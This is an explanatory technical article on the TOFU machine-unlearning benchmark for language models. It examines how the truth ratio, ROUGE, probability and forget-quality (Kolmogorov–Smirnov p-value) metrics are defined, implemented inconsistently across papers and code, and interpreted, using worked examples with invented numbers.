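# The truth ratio, forget quality and model utility metrics of the TOFU unlearning benchmark

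## The TOFU task and the model that never saw the data

TOFU, short for Task of Fictitious Unlearning, is a benchmark for machine unlearning in large language models. Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on some of its data. In *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) at Carnegie Mellon University finetuned language models (trained existing models a little further) on facts about 200 fictitious authors, then tried to make the models forget some of those authors. The benchmark grades the result with three linked metrics. The truth ratio compares a model's probabilities for wrong and right answers, forget quality is a statistical comparison with a model that never trained on the forgotten authors, and model utility measures how much of its other knowledge the model retains.

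The demand for unlearning comes largely from privacy law. Maini and colleagues consider a private person who appears in a single Wikipedia article. A model trained on a crawl of the web may answer questions about that person, who may want the information removed, and the "right to be forgotten" in European law gives such a request some force. Retraining the model without the article would certainly remove it, but retraining a large model for every request costs far too much, so researchers look for cheaper ways to adjust the trained weights.

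It is hard to tell whether such an adjustment has worked. Asking the model questions is not enough, because a model that replies "I don't know" may have learned only to reply that way. One method in the TOFU paper trains models to do this, using a hundred stock replies. A model can also stop producing the sentence it trained on but still give the fact in other words, or fail on one phrasing of a question but answer another. *OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment by Doshi and Stickland in which just rewording the questions could raise the scores of supposedly unlearned models tenfold.

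### Two hundred invented authors

For each author, the researchers chose a place and year of birth, a gender, a genre and the parents' occupations, and GPT-4 made up a fitting name, an award and some book titles. GPT-4 then wrote 20 questions with detailed answers about each of the 200 authors, for 4,000 pairs in all. A typical question is what genre Carmen Montenegro predominantly writes in, and the answer is "Carmen Montenegro predominantly writes in the genre of Historical Fiction."

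In a trial run, GPT-4 invented 50 authors from a generic prompt. Most were born between 1970 and 1980, very often in 1975, and their book titles were full of "echoes", "shadows", "tides" and "whispers". These patterns come from GPT-4's training data, and a model under test may have learned them too, which would give it a second source for facts it is supposed to have learned only from TOFU. The final prompt therefore fixes the attributes beforehand and seeds the book titles with words from real titles on Goodreads. This made the authors much more varied, though they all still follow one template.

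The benchmark has three levels of difficulty:

| Share to forget | Authors to forget | Questions to forget | Questions to retain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2 | 40 | 3,960 |
| 5% | 10 | 200 | 3,800 |
| 10% | 20 | 400 | 3,600 |

Each unlearning task covers whole authors, so the retained data contains no questions about a forgotten author. TOFU also requires that the computation used for unlearning grow only in proportion to the number of examples to forget, which rules out retraining.

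The evaluation uses four sets of questions. The forget set contains the question-answer pairs the model should forget, and the retain set covers the remaining invented authors, who are the most similar to the forgotten ones. Questions about real authors are less closely related, because the subject is similar but the model learned about them in its original training. Questions about world facts are the least related. The sets vary in this way because a network does not store each piece of knowledge separately, so an update aimed at one author can also damage related knowledge. In one of the paper's runs, the damage followed this order, and performance fell sharply on the retain set, less on real authors and hardly at all on world facts.

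### Three models, one standard

The comparisons involve three models built on the same base model, such as Llama-2-7B. The finetuned model is trained on all 4,000 pairs, and applying an unlearning method to it produces the unlearned model. The retain-only model is the base model trained on the retain set alone, so it has never been trained on the forgotten authors. It is the standard of success because unlearning aims to produce a model that behaves as if the data had never been there.

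A model that never saw the data still answers a fair number of questions about the forgotten authors correctly, which is evidence against defining forgetting as getting every question wrong. *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions* (2025) used GPT-4o to judge whether a model's answers revealed specific information from the reference answers. For a Llama-3.1-8B model finetuned on all of TOFU, 98.25% of answers to direct questions did. For the retain-only model, the figure was still 23.75%. It answered correctly, for example, that the invented writer Hsiao Yun-Hwa identifies as a member of the LGBTQ+ community, and that nobody had adapted Adib Jarrah's works for the screen. Some of these look more like good guesses than leaks, and the common template makes guessing easier. Gradient Difference, one of the standard unlearning methods, overshot by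 reducing the rate to zero and giving answers that the retain-only model would hardly ever produce.

The same paper draws a different conclusion from its numbers, arguing that if even the retain-only model reveals facts, the practical goal should be to minimise leakage, whatever a retain-only model would do. This is reasonable for a company that must keep certain facts out of its product, but the goal concerns outputs, so a filter could meet it without changing the model.

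### Why TOFU does not use the formal test

There is a stricter version of "as if the data had never been there", which researchers adapted from differential privacy. Training has a random element: the order of the examples depends on a seed, so the same data yields a slightly different model each time. The formal condition, called (ε, δ)-unlearning, therefore compares two distributions of models, those that retraining could produce and those that unlearning could produce. For every set M of possible models it requires

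Pr[retrained model is in M] ≤ e^ε × Pr[unlearned model is in M] + δ

and the same with the two models swapped. If ε and δ are both zero, the distributions are identical. With δ at zero and ε at 0.1, no outcome can be more than about 10.5% likelier under one procedure than under the other.

Checking this takes a great many models. Triantafillou, Kairouz and colleagues (2024), in *Are we making progress in unlearning?*, describe how they did it for a competition in which entrants had to unlearn faces from a model that estimates people's ages. They trained a number of original models and the same number of retrained ones, each with its own seed, and applied the unlearning method to every original. For each forgotten face they then looked for the rule that best separated the outputs of the unlearned models from those of the retrained models. If FPR and FNR are the rule's error rates on the two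 groups, the estimate of ε is the larger of

log((1 − δ − FPR) / FNR) and log((1 − δ − FNR) / FPR).

With δ at zero, a rule that errs half the time on both groups gives log 1, or zero, meaning nobody can tell the models apart. A rule that errs one time in ten on both groups gives log 9, about 2.2. A single model in each group isn't enough to estimate these error rates. According to Maini and colleagues, the competition's guidelines called for more than 500 copies, which they rule out for language models as too expensive.

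TOFU instead compares one unlearned model with one retain-only model and gets its distribution from their results on the 40, 200 or 400 questions in the forget set. This takes far less compute but is a weaker test, because variation between questions differs from variation between training runs. Two models may agree on these questions even when their weights are far apart. Maini and colleagues list the approximation among the benchmark's limitations. *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* (2026) adds that success on a fixed set of questions is limited evidence about whether the information remains accessible in other ways.

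Because the authors in the TOFU dataset are invented, no pretraining corpus contains them, and building a reference model doesn't require repeating the pretraining. A short finetuning run on the retain set is enough, and the result can serve for every unlearning method that starts from the same base model and has the same authors to forget. The entire original study ran on two A6000 graphics cards.

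### Who has a retain-only model?

Outside the benchmark, developers usually don't have a retain-only model, meaning one trained without the data to be forgotten. Miao, Hu and colleagues (2025) make this their main complaint about forget quality in *Towards Evaluation for Real-World LLM Unlearning*, and add that a developer who did have such a model could use it and skip the unlearning. They propose starting from the original open model instead and correcting for the effect of the retained data with a separate validation set. Dorna and colleagues, three of whom also worked on TOFU, partly agree. When they tuned eight unlearning methods for a comparison, they left out the metrics that need a retain-only model because relying on them for tuning would be impractical.

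The original paper describes learning by finetuning as a limitation "by design". Finetuning lets the researchers control how often each author appears in a model's training data without searching a pretraining corpus, and it means the retain-only model takes little compute to train.

That seems a good answer for a benchmark, which compares methods in a setting where the right result is available. The setting can be artificial as long as the ranking of methods carries over to real models. It seems a poor answer for an audit, because forget quality doesn't help a regulator check one deployed system, where the right result isn't available. It is also unclear whether the ranking carries over, since a network may store facts from a few passes of finetuning differently from facts learned in pretraining. *Hubble* (2025), a suite of models pretrained with and without certain inserted texts, provides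 a reference at that larger scale that never saw those texts. None of the three unlearning methods tested on its largest model matched the reference on the forgotten text while keeping the rest intact.

This standard also figures in a dispute over terminology. In *Position*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, Yoon, Jun and No (2026) would reserve "machine unlearning" for making a model nearly indistinguishable from one retrained without a precisely specified forget set. They would use other names for teaching a model to refuse or suppressing dangerous knowledge. TOFU fits their definition because it specifies its forget set exactly and compares unlearned models with a retrained reference. They criticize later papers that use the TOFU data but drop the retain-only model and count unlearning as successful when the old answer no longer appears. Some object that retraining is infeasible,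 but Yoon and colleagues reply that the goal is still distinct even if it is hard to reach. They say researchers without the ideal reference should name a substitute, such as the last checkpoint before the disputed data was introduced, and state what it approximates.

In *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026) want to call equivalence to retraining "untraining" and keep "unlearning" for removing a whole concept when the forget set contains only some examples of it. The choice matters little for TOFU because, as they note, the two goals coincide when the forget set contains every training example of the concept, and a TOFU forget set contains every question about each author in it.

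### Length-normalised probability

The simplest thing to measure is how probable the model finds the correct answer. A language model gives each token (a word or piece of a word) a probability in light of the question and the tokens before it, and the product of these is P(a|q), the probability of answer a given question q. Products shrink with length. Ten tokens at 0.9 each give 0.35 and thirty give 0.04, although the model is equally sure of every token in both. TOFU therefore raises the product to the power of one over the number of tokens:

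P(a|q)^(1/|a|)

which is 0.9 in both cases. This is the geometric mean of the token probabilities. It is also e^(−loss), where the loss is the quantity that finetuning on TOFU minimises. Finetuning thus pushes the number up directly, and gradient ascent, the crudest unlearning method, runs the same training in reverse and pushes it down directly. A low value on the forget set is then weak evidence of forgetting, since it is the very thing the method optimised.

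For real authors and world facts the measure takes a multiple-choice form. Each question comes with several possible answers, and the score is the correct one's share of the total, P(a₁|q) / (P(a₁|q) + … + P(aₙ|q)). If the correct answer has probability 0.02 and three wrong ones have 0.01, 0.006 and 0.004, the score is 0.5. (The paper's text gives this formula with raw probabilities, while its overview of the scaling shows the length-normalised form.)

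Measuring probability can reveal that the old answer is still likely under the model even after the model has started generating a different one. But the metric covers only one wording, so an unlearning method can lower the probability of the exact training sentence while shifting it to paraphrases that contain the same fact. There is also no natural target value, because two retain-only models trained with different seeds may assign different probabilities to the same answer.

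### ROUGE-L recall

The other simple measure, ROUGE-L recall, scores the text the model generates when it picks the most probable token at each step. It is the share of the reference answer's words that appear in the model's answer in the same order. The reference answer about Carmen Montenegro has ten words. A model that answers "Carmen Montenegro predominantly writes in the genre of Romance" reproduces eight of them and scores 0.8, even though the genre is wrong. The correct answer "She is known for historical fiction" scores only 0.2. Miao and colleagues give a similar example, in which an answer that misnames the author of Harry Potter scores higher than one that names her correctly, because the rest of its wording matches the reference.

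TOFU's long, self-contained answers make this worse because they repeat much of the question. Before finetuning, when the models had no information about the authors, Llama-2-7B already scored 0.36 on TOFU questions and the smaller Phi-1.5 scored 0.44. Finetuning raised these scores to 0.98 and 0.87. A blanket refusal scores close to zero, well below the score of a model never trained on data about the authors, so a lower score on the forget set is not always better.

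Dorna and colleagues tested how well each measure detects whether a model knows the forget-set facts. They trained 30 models on those facts in various formats and 30 on similar material that lacked them, then computed how often a model from the first group outscores one from the second. Random guessing would give 0.5 and a perfect measure 1. Probability reached 0.82 and ROUGE 0.79.

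## The truth ratio: comparing wrong answers with right ones

In the same test the truth ratio reached 0.95, higher than any of the other eleven metrics. It compares the probability a model assigns to false answers to a question with the probability it assigns to a true one. It doesn't use the text the model generates, so a model can't pass by saying "I don't know". It also doesn't use the exact sentence the model trained on.

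### The formula and its parts

For each TOFU question, GPT-4 wrote a paraphrase of the correct answer and five perturbed answers, which keep the paraphrase's template but get the fact wrong. Maini and colleagues define the truth ratio R as

R = [mean of P(â|q)^(1/|â|) over the five perturbed answers â] / P(ã|q)^(1/|ã|)

where ã is the paraphrased answer. A low value means that the model favours the truth.

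For the question about Carmen Montenegro's genre, the paraphrase is "Carmen Montenegro's primary literary genre is Historical Fiction", and one of the perturbed answers is "Carmen Montenegro's primary literary genre is Romance".

The formula uses a paraphrase because finetuning and gradient ascent directly change the probability of the trained sentence. Using the trained sentence in the comparison would favor it for its familiar wording after finetuning, and could miss knowledge that remains after unlearning.

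The wrong answers share the paraphrase's template for a similar reason. If "Romance" came in a clumsier sentence than "Historical Fiction", the model might give it a lower probability because of the wording rather than the genre. Averaging over five wrong answers limits the influence of any one of them, since one wrong genre may be plausible for a novelist of that name and another absurd. The reference answers still influence the result, and Cho, Hwang and colleagues argue in *Reference-specific unlearning metrics can hide the truth* that forget quality is highly sensitive to them.

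Length normalisation stops the ratio from favouring the shorter answer, but it also pulls the ratio towards 1 when long answers differ in only a few tokens. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a right and a wrong answer have ten tokens each and differ only in the last one, to which the model gives a probability of 0.9 in the right answer and 0.001 in the wrong one. The right answer is then 900 times as likely as the wrong one. The probabilities of the nine shared tokens cancel out, so the ratio is the tenth root of 1/900, or 0.51. If the answers had thirty tokens and still differed only in the last one, the ratio would be 0.80.

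TOFU's answers are long and repeat much of the question, so a model with a ratio of 0.5 can still very strongly prefer the true answer. For the same reason, ratios for different questions aren't directly comparable. Comparing two models on the same questions avoids this problem because the answers stay the same.

### A worked example

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the finetuned model gives the paraphrase about Carmen Montenegro a length-normalised probability of 0.6, and gives the five wrong answers 0.10, 0.05, 0.05, 0.15 and 0.05. The wrong answers average 0.08, so the truth ratio is 0.08 / 0.6, or about 0.13, which is lower than real models usually have.

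If an unlearning method lowers the probability of the paraphrase to 0.3 while the average for the wrong answers rises to 0.15, the ratio is 0.5. If the method continues until the paraphrase falls to 0.05 and the wrong answers still average 0.15, the ratio is 3, and the model gives almost any wrong genre a higher probability than the right one.

An unlearned model should have the same truth ratio as the retain-only model, which need not be 1. Even without training on the forgotten data, a model can assign a higher probability to one answer than to another. Historical fiction may be a more likely genre than the alternatives GPT-4 generated, or the author's name and the common template may make the right answer easier to guess. If the retain-only model gives the paraphrase 0.2 and the wrong answers an average of 0.16, its ratio is 0.8, and an unlearned model should also have a ratio of 0.8 on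 this question. A ratio of 3 would not indicate better forgetting, because the model would have learned to avoid the right answer, which is itself a trace of the data.

Published results follow the same pattern. Wizwand's *Machine Unlearning on TOFU*, a web page that collects benchmark scores, lists January 2026 results in which the truth ratio on the forget set averages 0.475 for the finetuned model and 0.627 for the retain-only model. Most of the listed unlearning methods barely changed the finetuned model's ratio, and Gradient Difference lowered it slightly, to 0.457.

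AltPO, which trains the model to prefer plausible false alternatives to the forgotten facts, overshot the retain-only average, reaching 0.652. It came closer to that average than any other method, but its forget quality in the same list is 0. Two models can have similar average truth ratios while their ratios differ widely from question to question, so forget quality compares whole distributions.

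A broken model can also have a ratio near the target. If a model produces gibberish and gives every answer about the same tiny probability, say 0.0001, its ratio is about 1. Maini and colleagues acknowledge that such a model can match the retain-only model's truth ratio and rely on model utility to detect it.

### One name, several quantities

Papers and code use the name "truth ratio" for several different numbers. For questions the model should still answer correctly, Maini and colleagues convert the ratio to max(0, 1 − R), so that a higher score is better. The finetuned model in the example would score 0.87. Any ratio of 1 or more scores zero, so the score doesn't distinguish a model that gives wrong answers slightly higher probability than right ones from a model that gives them much higher probability.

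The released code also differs from the printed formula. In *The implementation of Truth Ratio and Probability is different from the definition*, a GitHub thread on the TOFU code, users and developers discuss two differences. One is that the code averages log-probabilities, which gives a geometric mean of the wrong answers' probabilities, while the paper uses an arithmetic mean. In the example, the geometric mean is 0.072 and the ratio is 0.12, barely different from 0.13.

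The gap grows when the wrong answers are uneven. If one of them had a probability of 0.36 and the other four 0.01 each, the arithmetic mean would still be 0.08 and the ratio 0.13, but with the geometric mean the ratio would be 0.03. A single probable wrong answer can raise the arithmetic version a lot, while the geometric version is high only when all the wrong answers are fairly probable. A commenter in the thread sees no great advantage either way and would use the arithmetic mean because it is simpler.

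The other departure is to take the smaller of the ratio and its inverse, min(R, 1/R), on the forget set. Dorna and colleagues also attribute this version to TOFU and call it "privacy-oriented". It penalises a preference in either direction, so the highest possible score is 1. But it gives opposite failures the same score. A ratio of 3 scores 0.33, and so does a ratio of 0.33 from a model that still knows the answer.

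Dorna and colleagues replaced it in their own tests because they wanted a measure of knowledge. Their truth ratio is

right / (right + wrong)

where "right" is the probability of the paraphrased answer and "wrong" that of an incorrect one. With the average of the five wrong answers as "wrong", the example gives 0.6 / 0.68, or 0.88. This is the same as 1 / (1 + R), so it puts models in the reverse order from the paper's ratio, and 0.5 means no preference.

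| Version | Finetuned model (0.6 right, 0.08 wrong) | Retain-only model (0.2 right, 0.16 wrong) | Overshot model (0.05 right, 0.15 wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R, as in the paper | 0.13 | 0.80 | 3.00 |
| max(0, 1 − R) | 0.87 | 0.20 | 0 |
| min(R, 1/R) | 0.13 | 0.80 | 0.33 |
| right / (right + wrong) | 0.88 | 0.56 | 0.25 |

The minimum may explain why one user in the GitHub thread found that the base Phi model averaged only 0.759 on the forget set. That model had never seen TOFU, so it should have been the most indifferent between right and wrong answers. (The finetuned and unlearned models were around 0.5.) If the figure comes from the released code, a model would score 1 only if its ratio were exactly 1 on every question, not just on average. For example, if half the questions have a ratio of 0.75 and the other half 1.33, the plain average is 1.04, but taking the minimum turns every 1.33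 into 0.75, so the average becomes 0.75.

Another suggestion in the thread was to divide the probability of the most likely wrong answer by that of the paraphrase, which would give 0.15 / 0.6, or 0.25, in the example. This ratio is below 1 only when the paraphrase is more probable than every wrong answer. Older truth-ratio numbers may not be comparable with newer ones. When a user in the thread could not reproduce the paper's truth-ratio curves for real authors and world facts, a developer posted a corrected figure and said the team had fixed a bug in the original implementation.

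Papers disagree about whether a higher or lower truth ratio is better because so many versions of the metric are in use. In the original paper, higher is better on the forget set, but only up to the retain-only model's value. Higher is also better in the January 2026 results on Wizwand, since the retain-only model scores above the finetuned one.

*UnlearningSoup* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) follows Dorna and colleagues' metrics and takes the harmonic mean of the forget-set truth ratio, ROUGE, paraphrased probability and extraction strength (how little of an answer a model needs to see before it can complete the rest). The other three metrics rise with knowledge, so the combination makes sense only if the truth ratio does too, and in that paper a lower truth ratio means more forgetting. A reader who sees a truth ratio of 0.6 in a table needs to know which formula produced it to interpret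 it.

### How well does it detect knowledge?

Dorna and colleagues tested the metrics on 60 Llama-3.2-1B models, using the 400 questions of the largest forget set. Thirty models had learned the facts in that set, either from the original question-answer pairs, from paraphrased answers or from Wikipedia-style biographies. The 30 models without the facts had trained on the retain set alone, or on the retain set plus either false answers to the forget-set questions or biographies of real celebrities. Each group therefore had three variants, and each variant was trained with five learning rates and two stopping points, which gave ten models per variant.

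The variety makes the test harder because a metric that only detects familiar wording will not distinguish between a model that learned the facts from biographies and one trained on text about celebrities.

| Metric | Detects knowledge | Withstands quantization | Withstands relearning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction strength | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| Exact memorization | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.59 | 0.80 |
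| Truth ratio | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.43 | 0.73 |
| Paraphrased probability | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.73 |
| Probability | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| ROUGE | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.70 |

Paraphrased probability, the denominator of the truth ratio, detects knowledge with a score of only 0.71 on its own. Most of the truth ratio's advantage comes from comparing that probability with the probabilities of wrong answers. A model that trained for longer, or on sentences of this type, is likely to assign a higher probability to every such sentence, whether true or false, and the ratio cancels much of that increase.

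The 0.95 may slightly overstate how well the metric works. Ten of the 30 models without the facts had learned false answers to the test questions, which should raise the probability of wrong answers in general and make these models easy to identify with this metric.

### Relearning, and what it proves

For the rest of the test, Dorna and colleagues took about 400 models that had been through unlearning with one of eight methods, and checked whether a metric's result of "forgotten" still held after two interventions. They left out models that had lost more than 20% of their utility and models that didn't count as unlearned on the metric being tested before the interventions, so each metric was judged on its own selection of models.

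One intervention was quantization, which stores the weights at lower precision (here four bits) to save memory. Quantization adds no information, so if a metric indicates more knowledge afterwards, it must have missed some of the model's knowledge before. The truth ratio did well on this test, scoring 0.92.

The other was relearning, in which the researchers trained both the unlearned models and retain-only models on the whole forget set for one epoch (one pass through the data). The score is the change in the retain-only model's metric divided by the change in the unlearned model's, capped at 1. If the metric rises by 0.2 for the retain-only model and by 0.4 for the unlearned one, the score is 0.5.

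The truth ratio scored 0.43, the second worst of the twelve metrics. This means, roughly, that the unlearned models moved back towards the truth more than twice as far as models learning the facts for the first time. Dorna and colleagues take this as a sign that the knowledge was still there and the metric had failed to detect it. This low score is why the truth ratio came third overall despite being the best detector.

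Other researchers doubt that relearning tests show this. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), three of whom also worked on TOFU, argue in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* that some of these tests teach the model the information they are supposed to uncover. They wrote 2,000 multiple-choice questions about TOFU's fictional authors, ten for each, and finetuned Phi-1.5 on 100, 200 or 500 of them. Phi-1.5 came out before TOFU, so its original training data could not have included these authors. Finetuning still significantly raised its accuracy on held-out questions about other authors.

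Since facts about one invented author shouldn't reveal anything about another, the improvement must come from regularities in the dataset. So in relearning tests that use only retained data, a better score on the forgotten authors doesn't necessarily mean that the model has recovered facts about them.

Prompts can also supply information themselves. Feng and colleagues examined an attack that aims to recover what an unlearned model still knows by searching for a 100-token string to put before each question. On a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology, they estimate that such a string can carry about 1,500 bits, while the answers the attack recovered amount to about 1,430 bits.

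To check whether this happens, they overfitted a small Llama model to the test and used seven test questions to find a string that worked on that model. When they gave the string to the original Llama model, which had not trained on the test, its accuracy rose from 39.9% to 53.8%.

They also found that results depend on the form of the answer. With one such string, a model scored 53.9% when choosing a letter but 26.3% when it had to write the answer out. The truth ratio is open to a similar objection, since it compares the probabilities a model assigns to sentences that someone else wrote.

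Feng and colleagues recommend putting as little new information as possible into the model during evaluation, and reporting how much is allowed. Relearning can still be informative. They cite an experiment by Łucki and colleagues in which finetuning on five examples from outside the forget set raised an unlearned model's accuracy on hazardous biology from 29.9% to 62.4%, almost the 64.4% it had before unlearning. Five examples can hardly teach a model that much biology, so most of the knowledge was probably still there.

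Dorna and colleagues' test trains models on the forget set itself, so it injects as much information as such a test could. The retain-only models get the same training as a control, and only the difference between the two kinds of model counts against the metric. This answers most of the objection, but the two kinds of model may already differ in relevant ways before that training.

Suppose (again with invented numbers) that on Dorna and colleagues' version of the truth ratio, a retain-only model starts at 0.5, an unlearned model that overshot starts at 0.3, and both reach 0.8 after relearning. The retain-only model has gained 0.3 and the unlearned one 0.5, so the metric scores 0.6 and looks unreliable, even though the unlearned model has no more knowledge than the other after relearning. The filters don't exclude such models, because an overshot model easily counts as unlearned and may keep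 most of its utility. Some of the truth ratio's poor result may therefore come from overshooting rather than hidden knowledge. Comparing where the models end up, as well as how far they move, would help tell the two apart.

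## Forget quality: a statistical test against the retain-only model

Forget quality is the p-value of a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test that compares the truth ratios of the unlearned model with those of the retain-only model. Maini and colleagues calculate the truth ratio for every question in the forget set with both models, which gives two lists of 40 ratios for the smallest forget set. The test checks whether the two lists could plausibly have come from the same distribution.

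### From truth ratios to a p-value

For any number x, let F_U(x) be the share of the unlearned model's ratios that are x or lower, and F_R(x) the same share for the retain-only model. Plotted against x, each share is a staircase that climbs from 0 to 1. The KS statistic D is the largest vertical gap between the two staircases:

D = max over x of |F_U(x) − F_R(x)|

Suppose (with invented numbers) that 30 of the unlearned model's 40 ratios are 0.6 or lower, but only 12 of the retain-only model's 40 are. At x = 0.6 the curves are at 0.75 and 0.30, a gap of 0.45. If the gap is no larger anywhere else, D is 0.45.

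The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if both lists were random draws from the same distribution. When each list has n ratios, the formula in the TOFU paper simplifies to

p ≈ 2e^(−nD²)

With n = 40 and D = 0.45, this gives a p-value of 0.0006 (an exact calculation gives 0.0005). Chance would rarely produce such a large gap, so the test treats the two models as different. A p-value near 1 means the curves almost coincide.

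Maini and colleagues rejected the more familiar Wilcoxon test and paired t-test because these compare medians or means and can miss other differences between two lists. Suppose the retain-only model has a ratio of 0.8 on every question. The unlearned model has 0.4 on half of them, where it still retains the facts, and 1.2 on the other half, where unlearning has gone too far. Both models average 0.8, so a t-test would show no difference, but the KS statistic is 0.5 and the p-value is below 0.0001 even with 40 questions.

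The TOFU paper also rejects raw probabilities for the test, because they differ even between retain-only models, and ROUGE, because two very different answers can have the same low score.

Many papers report the base-10 logarithm of the p-value, since the p-values of failed methods can differ by dozens of orders of magnitude. On this scale 0 is the best score and the usual threshold of 0.05 becomes −1.3. The logarithm lets failed methods fit on one chart, but it can make small improvements look huge. Miao and colleagues built a metric that applies the same test to the probabilities of an answer's key words. On their largest forget set, the best unlearning method raised the score of a Phi-1.5 model from about 2 × 10⁻⁶⁰ to 4 × 10⁻⁵³, which they list as a 23-million-fold gain. The formula above implies that the gap shrank by only about 6%.

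### Forty questions or four hundred

Forget quality depends on the number of questions as well as the gap, so a model with the same gap can pass the test on a small forget set and fail it badly on a large one.

| Questions in the forget set | Gap at which p = 0.05 | p-value for a gap of 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.30 | 0.77 |
| 200 | 0.14 | 0.02 |
| 400 | 0.10 | 0.0002 |

A gap of 0.15 is realistic. Maini and colleagues compared two retain-only models, one trained on 90% of TOFU and one on 99%, using the 40 questions that neither had seen. The p-value was 0.7659, which corresponds to a gap of exactly 0.15. On 400 questions, the same gap would be clear evidence of a difference, even though neither model was trained on the authors in question. In practice, the gap between two such models should be smaller on a larger set, because the curves get smoother. The 90% and 95% models share 200 unseen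 questions, and their p-value of 0.87 corresponds to a gap of about 0.06.

A real difference between models does not shrink in this way, so adding questions drives its p-value towards zero. In Miao and colleagues' results, the same finetuned Phi-1.5 model, which has unlearned nothing, scores about 5 × 10⁻⁵ on their metric when the forget set is 2% of the data, 2 × 10⁻²⁷ at 10% and 2 × 10⁻⁶⁰ at 20%. Forget quality scores on TOFU's 1% and 10% tasks therefore aren't comparable, and a method that passes only the 1% task may have done equally well on both.

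One remedy is to report a distance between the distributions instead of the p-value. *CLEAR* (2024), a benchmark that adds pictures of the fictitious authors to TOFU, does this. Its developers trained ten models on growing shares of their data, from 10% to 100%, and compared each model's truth ratios with those of the model trained on all the data. A good measure should show the models getting steadily closer to that final model. The p-value was the same at 10% and 20% and out of order between 60% and 80%, while the Jensen–Shannon and Wasserstein distances showed the expected trend.

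This is only limited evidence against the p-value. If every comparison uses the same questions, a larger gap always means a lower p-value, so the disorder must already have been in the gaps. Some of it may be noise, since there is only one model per step. *CLEAR* instead defines forget quality as 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon distance, but a model that has unlearned nothing already scores 0.85 on this scale, or 0.97 with a different base model. Most of the unlearning methods in the main comparison also score 0.84 or 0.85, so the new score barely distinguishes them from no unlearning.

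### Reading a p-value above 0.05

Several papers count unlearning as successful when the p-value is above 0.05. They include *Alternate Preference Optimization for Unlearning Factual Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2024), which introduced AltPO, and *DP2Unlearning* (Al Mahmud, Jebreel and colleagues, 2025). *DP2Unlearning* also describes the p-value as the probability that the two samples come from the same distribution.

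The p-value is calculated by assuming that the two distributions are the same, so it doesn't measure how likely that is. A high p-value means that the test found no clear difference, and with 40 questions it can miss a big one. A gap of 0.30 gives an exact p-value of 0.054, so a model can pass when 60% of its ratios lie below some value and only 30% of the retain-only model's do. Al Mahmud and colleagues defend the 0.05 threshold by pointing to TOFU's 4,000 questions, but the test uses only those in the forget set.

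Showing that two models are alike would require setting a maximum tolerable gap in advance, then showing that the true gap is smaller. The gap between retain-only models trained with different seeds would be a natural basis for setting that maximum.

A score of 0.9 also does not mean better forgetting than 0.5. If an unlearned model were equivalent to the retain-only model, and the two lists were independent, every p-value between 0 and 1 would be about equally likely, so the difference between 0.9 and 0.5 would be luck. With 40 questions, the score also changes in large steps. Gaps of five, six, seven and eight fortieths give p-values of 0.92, 0.77, 0.58 and 0.40, so a few questions can move a method a long way up or down a ranking.

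Miao and colleagues made retain-only models unlearn some unrelated TOFU questions, and criticized forget quality for being sensitive to the change. Their robustness scores imply that it fell from 1 to 0.37 for Phi-1.5 and to 0.46 for Llama-2-7B. Both values are unremarkable as p-values, and on 400 questions 0.37 would correspond to a gap of less than 0.07. The drops would only look large if forget quality were read as a grade. The criticism fairly applies to papers that rank methods by their exact p-values, but it doesn't show that the test wrongly rejects these models.

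The test also doesn't match the two models' ratios by question. Suppose the retain-only model has a ratio of 0.5 on all 20 questions about one forgotten author and 1.0 on all 20 about the other, and the unlearned model has the reverse. The models' ratios differ on every question, but their sorted lists are identical, so the gap is zero and forget quality is 1, the maximum.

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test also assumes that the two lists are independent, but here both models answer the same questions. A fact that is easy to guess will tend to have a low ratio in both lists, which keeps the curves closer together than they would be with independent samples and raises the p-values. Results from Maini and colleagues fit this explanation. They compared three retain-only models in pairs, on forget data and on retained data, and all six p-values were above 0.75. With independent samples, only about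 a quarter would be expected to be that high. The six comparisons overlap, so this is only suggestive. A test on the question-by-question differences between the two models would avoid both problems.

### Models that know nothing and fail

Maini and colleagues checked forget quality on models whose training history they knew. They listed the results a sensible test should give, then ran the test with Llama-2-7B. On retained data, the results were as expected. The retain-only models were indistinguishable from the finetuned model, with p-values of 0.90 or more, but clearly different from the original pretrained model and from a model with random weights.

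On the forget data, a retain-only model should differ from the finetuned model, which knows the answers, and match the other two models, which don't know them. The results only partly matched these expectations. The table gives the p-values, with the approximate gaps they imply in brackets.

| Retain-only model compared with | Expected p-value | 40 questions | 200 questions | 400 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
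| Finetuned model | Low | 0.0005 (0.45) | 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ (0.41) | 1 × 10⁻¹⁹ (0.33) |
| Pretrained model | High | 0.165 (0.25) | 0.030 (0.145) | 0.003 (0.13) |
| Random weights | High | 0.0005 (0.45) | 3 × 10⁻¹³ (0.38) | 2 × 10⁻¹⁹ (0.33) |

The random model failed all three comparisons, by about as much as the finetuned model did. The pretrained model passed only on 40 questions, where its gap was largest. The paper nevertheless concludes that the test can't distinguish the pretrained model from the retain-only ones on forget data, and that the results confirm the choice of metric. (It is also inconsistent about one number. A figure caption assigns the p-value of 2 × 10⁻¹⁹ to the finetuned model, while the table of results assigns it to the random one.)

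Neither model was trained on any TOFU author, so these results show that a model can get a forget quality of almost zero without having learned anything about the forgotten authors. The score measures how closely a model resembles one particular finetuned model, and lack of knowledge is only part of that resemblance.

The rest comes largely from the retain set. Training on thousands of questions about invented authors changes the probabilities a model gives to sentences about any invented author, including authors absent from its training data. Miao and colleagues' correction is meant to remove this shift. It takes the gap between the unlearned model and the original open model on the forget set, then subtracts the gap between the same two models on questions neither was trained on. In tests on finetuned and retain-only models, the corrected score disagreed noticeably with a direct comparison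 against a retain-only model in only one of 200 trials with Phi-1.5 and in none with Llama-2-7B.

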